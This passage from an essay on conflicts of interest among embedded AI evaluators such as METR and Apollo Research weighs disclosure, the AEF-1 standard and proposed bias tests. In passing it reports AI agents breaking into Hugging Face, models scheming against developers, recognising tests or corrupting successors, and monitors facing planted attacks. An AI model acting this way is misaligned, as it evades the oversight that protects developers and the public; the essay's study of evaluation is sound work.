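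Suppose the evaluator fully discloses the omission. A careful reader adds back the missing 0.1, gets 1.9 and concludes that the developer is still below its threshold. The disclosure was honest and useful, but the reader's conclusion is wrong because the evaluator could not disclose the other 0.3.

An evaluator's statement that it stands by its conclusions can't fill this gap. The statement is evidence against deliberate misreporting, since an organisation that wanted to mislead probably wouldn't disclose so much about its own compromises. But a sincerely biased evaluator would make the same statement as an impartial one, and mean it. In the 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents suspected that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much.

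The critical findings are somewhat better evidence, because they show that METR's judgement does not simply follow the host's wishes. Like the auditors in the 2010 experiment, who rejected most of the doubtful accounting whoever had hired them, METR can be tough on its host and still be more lenient than it would have been with nothing at stake. Its verdict that a threshold was plausibly crossed may have been right, but an evaluator with no ties to the host might have concluded from the same files that the threshold was probably crossed.

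Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company had recently told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted material. The case shows that a reader can draw a firmer conclusion than the developer when an evaluator publishes enough of its numbers. It does not reveal a bias in METR's review of the August report, which dealt with models from July, months before the evidence Cotra discussed.

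To estimate an evaluator's unconscious bias, someone would need to compare its reading of a file with how people with no ties to the developer and no hope of further access read the same file. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence needed for that comparison.

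## Does the behavioural argument apply to AI evaluators who take no fee?

METR does not charge Anthropic for judging its safeguards. The behavioural argument began with a client who pays, but it can still apply without a fee because the fee was only one of several conditions behind it. An unpaid embedded evaluator avoids some of these conditions and meets others more fully than Ruth does at the oven company.

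| Condition | Unpaid evaluator, such as METR | Paid evaluator, such as Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the organisation examined | Mostly absent | Present, as in an audit |
| Ambiguity | Stronger than in an audit | Stronger than in an audit |
| Familiarity | Often stronger, and can predate the work | Probably similar to an audit |
| Delayed harm | Similar, with less feedback | Similar, with less feedback |
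| Unidentified victims | Weaker | Weaker |
| Fear of losing the relationship | Stronger for access, absent for fees | Present for both access and fees |

An evaluator who takes no fee may still be biased. In the 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents were biased even when their fee was fixed, but those agents had a side to represent. An embedded evaluator's job is to check the developer for the public, so the role may encourage scepticism.

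AI evaluators face more ambiguity than most auditors do. Ruth at least has records of past defaults and an accounting standard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of a METR report that the AI capabilities relevant to research are "getting harder to measure". METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete, judged by how long people take to do it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analyst found that one plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours might really be about 4 hours, or 23. The rate at which horizons double was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

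An evaluator can be familiar with a developer before an evaluation begins. Apollo Research says its pilot at OpenAI follows several joint studies, including one that tested OpenAI's training against scheming (a model covertly working against its developers). Apollo's staff may therefore have to judge methods they have already published an opinion on. Evaluators may also share a worry about AI with the developer's safety staff. In Bauer's experiments, shared values were enough to make auditors side with a client they had never met.

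As in accounting, an argument with the developer happens now and any harm comes later. But Ruth will learn within two years how many restaurants defaulted, whereas an evaluator who puts a model's risk of catastrophe at 1% may never learn whether that was right. Even if the true risk were 3% for each of ten models, there would be a 74% chance that none of them caused a catastrophe.

The people an AI evaluator's mistakes could harm are less remote from her than an auditor's victims are from the auditor. An AI catastrophe could harm the evaluator and everyone she knows, whereas Ruth probably owns no shares in the oven company. The evidence that people neglect unidentified victims was also weak.

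The risk of losing access may be the strongest remaining pressure. An audit firm with 400 clients can replace one, but METR's report in May covered just four developers, and only Anthropic can give METR access to its unreleased models. METR can also hope for more work, since OpenAI says, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that it has preliminarily agreed to a further assessment in which METR would test OpenAI's monitoring.

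### Friends, donors and future employers

Gyges flatly denies that METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic. The most serious objection is METR's social ties, which METR itself disclosed. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest, and that it would also matter if the accountant's bosses had such a history with the client's managers.

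Gyges also objects to METR's free use of developers' models. METR could resell this access for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure it never would.

The connection through donors is less direct. According to Gyges, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large source of money for AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient had also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient tacitly intended the money for METR but admits having no proof.

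Friendships probably cause more unconscious bias than these donors do. An evaluator may see a friend at lunch, but would have to trace the money through two organisations to work out whose shares might lose value after a critical report. It's also unclear what such donors want, since they both profit from Anthropic and fund research into the dangers of AI.

Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This objection is about capacity, but a small team also has less time to build its own case and may end up checking the developer's, as auditors often do with managers' estimates. Finally, Gyges notes that Anthropic can remove METR if its staff "don't play nice". A bank cannot remove its government supervisors. METR had not always claimed a supervisory role. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not intended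 to claim to be providing meaningful oversight.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity between the oil companies and their inspectors.

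Bak-Coleman also quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest. Staff write down the details and ask whether a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR who read them in full would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's answer, and people tend to underestimate their own bias. METR could show the details to a few dozen outsiders and ask them.

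These connections give readers reason to look for bias, but they don't establish a slant in any particular report. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a tie that is hard to interpret. METR helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluate models. An evaluator's experience may both inform and bias them, as with Ruth's knowledge of ski-resort pizzerias.

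### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model may do serious harm while the developer uses it internally, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

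An outsider with no ties to OpenAI could judge the finished model impartially and still miss the main danger, which is a good reason to accept some familiarity. But in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) sets out protections against pressure from developers. More than 100 people had signed it when it appeared in September. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. It also asks that developers not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Accenture seems to fail that last condition at Anthropic because it is the largest user of Claude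 Code.

Continued access could itself be a reward that depends on findings, if a developer withdraws it after an unwelcome report. The letter partly addresses this by calling for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after a critical conclusion, but it does not specify a minimum period during which a developer cannot remove an evaluator.

The letter also asks developers to give several organisations access and let them explain where they disagree. Anthropic is doing some of this, since it works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio and is talking to others. As with reviewers inside an audit firm, using several organisations helps more when their mistakes are independent. Organisations that share donors, former colleagues and a view of AI are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

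### What AEF-1 can detect

The Forum had already published a more formal standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists METR staff's contributions to the standard. Outsiders therefore have reason to examine AEF-1 closely, though evaluators also know best where developers can apply pressure.

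AEF-1 and the letter deal better with deliberate influence than with unconscious bias.

| Safeguard | Source | Deliberate influence | Unconscious bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer has no organisational or financial control | AEF-1 | Makes direct orders and threats harder | Removes one reason to favour the developer |
| Evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy | AEF-1 | Makes breaches easier to identify | Helps if the policy removes conflicted people |
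| Evaluator discloses potential conflicts | AEF-1 | Lets readers ask questions | Cannot reveal the size of any bias |
| Evaluator keeps editorial control | Letter | Stops a developer from rewriting conclusions | Does nothing for a belief that has already shifted |
| No reward depends on findings | Letter | Rules out bribes and bonuses | Removes one motive, but leaves friendship |
| Several evaluators take part | Letter | Makes it harder to suppress a finding | Helps if they do not share the same ties |
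| Funding survives a critical report | Letter | Makes threats less effective | Weakens the wish for a favourable answer |

In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 for missing even some conflicts that people know about. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic this autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them, but it could still accurately answer "No" to the checklist question. The question also misses people who have recently left such a company. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention that past job.

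Scientific journals have simple ways to close this gap. PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could ask about the same period and about any current discussions about a future job. Disclosing a prospective job would not stop it from affecting someone's judgement, so the evaluator should also take that person off the assessment.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The obvious financial motive here would be to judge OpenAI too harshly. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the arrangement on that ground. Bak-Coleman points out that the announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

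Donations from a competitor's staff can have a similar effect. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The donors attached no restrictions. Transluce is therefore assessing OpenAI, whose staff gave it less money than the staff of a rival, Anthropic. The policy requires Transluce to disclose such funding, where relevant, alongside its findings.

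Transluce goes further than disclosure in some cases. It removes from an evaluation anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. It may also subject people with other conflicts to extra scrutiny. These measures can reduce unconscious bias because they change who makes the judgement or who checks it. But extra scrutiny will reduce bias less if the reviewer has the same friends and donors as the person under review.

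### What an incentive model predicts

The honesty rule for auditors can also apply to an unpaid evaluator. V, the value of keeping the client, becomes the value of continued access, and L, the loss if a false report is exposed, is mainly lost trust among donors, readers and other developers.

Suppose access to a developer is worth 10 units to an evaluator, and publishing a serious criticism carries a 50% chance of losing it. The expected loss from honesty is then 5 units. A falsely favourable report has a 10% chance of exposure, which would lose the evaluator 80 units of reputation and future support. The expected loss from the false report is 8 units, so the evaluator does better by being honest.

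If the developer redacts so much evidence that the chance of exposure falls to 5%, the expected penalty drops to 4 units and the false report becomes the better choice. If a public promise of access then reduces the chance of removal from 50% to 20%, the expected loss from an honest report is only 2 units, so honesty is the better choice even with the redactions.

Under this model, refusing fees helps, but redaction rights and revocable access can undo some of the benefit. If the model is right, evaluators will be toughest on claims that outsiders can check later and softest on details that will stay private. The record partly fits this prediction. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning in May, but it also set a high threshold for contesting redactions. It told readers about that threshold, which an evaluator who cared only about keeping access probably would not have done.

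The behavioural view instead predicts that an evaluator whose belief has shifted will give a confidential estimate as favourable as the published one, even when the developer could never find out about it. Guaranteed access would remove a reason for bias in future work, but would not immediately correct a judgement the evaluator had already formed.

Reports can also favour developers without any evaluator being biased or dishonest. Developers could choose to admit evaluators who tend to reach milder conclusions. Each evaluator would sincerely report the same result whichever developer hosted them, but the public would hear mostly from the milder ones.

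### Could evaluators be biased towards alarm?

Some AI evaluators have something to gain from finding a problem that does not exist, whereas auditors usually have little. People often enter the field because they think AI could be catastrophic, and a frightening result makes their work look more important. Bak-Coleman traces much of the evaluators' growth to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has put large sums into preventing human extinction. Evaluators may therefore ask "Can I believe it?" of a frightening result and "Must I believe it?" of a reassuring one.

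Evaluators who take no fee may also want to expand their own role. In *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a critic at the blog flyingpenguin accuses METR of presenting a sixty-year-old problem as new in a brief about one of OpenAI's models. The critic argues that calling the problem new, urgent and invisible from outside helps justify deeper access and a permanent job for evaluators. That motive is plausible, but an evaluator who needed more access would also ask for it.

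Some of METR's results make AI look less alarming. METR left people's failed attempts at tasks out of its time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28–47%, so leaving them out made AI look less capable. METR also agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, though it disputed the argument for that conclusion.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. That finding is reassuring about how soon AI could automate this work. But the staff were also judging whether AI could do part of their own job, which gave them another reason to prefer that answer.

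An evaluator's commitment to AI safety and friendship with a developer can affect different findings, so they need not cancel each other out. Anthropic warns about powerful AI, so it may not be offended by a report that models in general are becoming dangerous. A report that Anthropic's own monitors failed would be much more awkward. The same evaluator could therefore overstate the general danger and understate the company's failings. Averaging the evaluator's errors across both subjects could hide both biases.

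### Testing evaluators without waiting for a catastrophe

The easiest test is to hide the developer's name from some evaluators. Evaluators often read a transcript of what a model did and decide whether it misbehaved. Researchers could remove identifying details from the transcripts, then tell only some evaluators, chosen at random, which company made the model. If embedded evaluators found less misbehaviour only when they saw their host's name, the name would be affecting their judgement.

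Suppose evaluators flag 30% of transcripts when they do not know the developer and 25% when they know it is their host. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a test would need about 1,250 judgements in each condition. Twenty-five evaluators reading 100 transcripts each would supply enough for both conditions, though the test would need somewhat more if each person's scores were correlated. Evaluators should also guess the developer afterwards, because a model's writing style may reveal who made it.

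Hiding the name would not reveal a general tendency towards alarm, because that could affect every score equally. To detect it, researchers would need to include transcripts with known answers, some containing planted misbehaviour and others containing harmless actions that look suspicious. Evaluators who flagged too many harmless transcripts would be too alarmist, and those who missed planted misbehaviour would be too lenient.

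A second test would compare teams that have different relationships with the developer. An embedded team would assess the developer's monitoring as usual. A second team, with no ties to the developer and no prospect of further access, would read the same complete file under the same confidentiality rules. A third would see only public information. Each team would forecast what share of planted attacks the monitors would catch, and each member would also give a confidential forecast, with a bonus for accuracy.

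Suppose the embedded team predicts that the monitors will catch 90%, the team with the file predicts 75% and the public-information team predicts 60%. If the monitors then catch 88%, working inside has helped the embedded team understand them. If they catch 74%, the team with the file was right, and working inside may have misled the embedded team. Either team could be lucky once, so researchers would have to repeat the exercise across many monitors and developers.

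Outsiders can already do a small part of this when METR publishes its data. ErnestScribbler, for example, reanalysed METR's data but could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, because METR had not released the data needed. METR could not publish most of its most informative evidence from the October assessment of Anthropic, so a second team would have to work under Anthropic's confidentiality rules.

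The most demanding test is to assign evaluators by lottery. At present, safety claims rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could also run the lottery. The money might come from a common fund that developers pay into, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests. Under that plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would start the fund. Developers would need to give up any say over which evaluators the fund paid, or they would still be choosing them indirectly.

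There are too few leading developers to learn much by comparing whole companies. A trial could instead randomise how evaluators are chosen for individual safety claims, such as the claim that training did not encourage a model to subvert its controls. Suppose six developers each submitted 20 claims a year, and a lottery chose the evaluator for half of them while the developer chose for the rest. With 60 claims in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 75% to 50%. A gap of 8 points, like the one among auditors in 2010, would take many years to detect.

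As in Gujarat, the lottery would need independent rechecks. Fewer approvals by randomly assigned evaluators could mean that developers had been choosing lenient ones, or that some evaluators had been assigned claims about systems they did not understand. Planted flaws would help distinguish these explanations. Evaluators who had become more impartial would find real flaws more often without rejecting sound systems more often.
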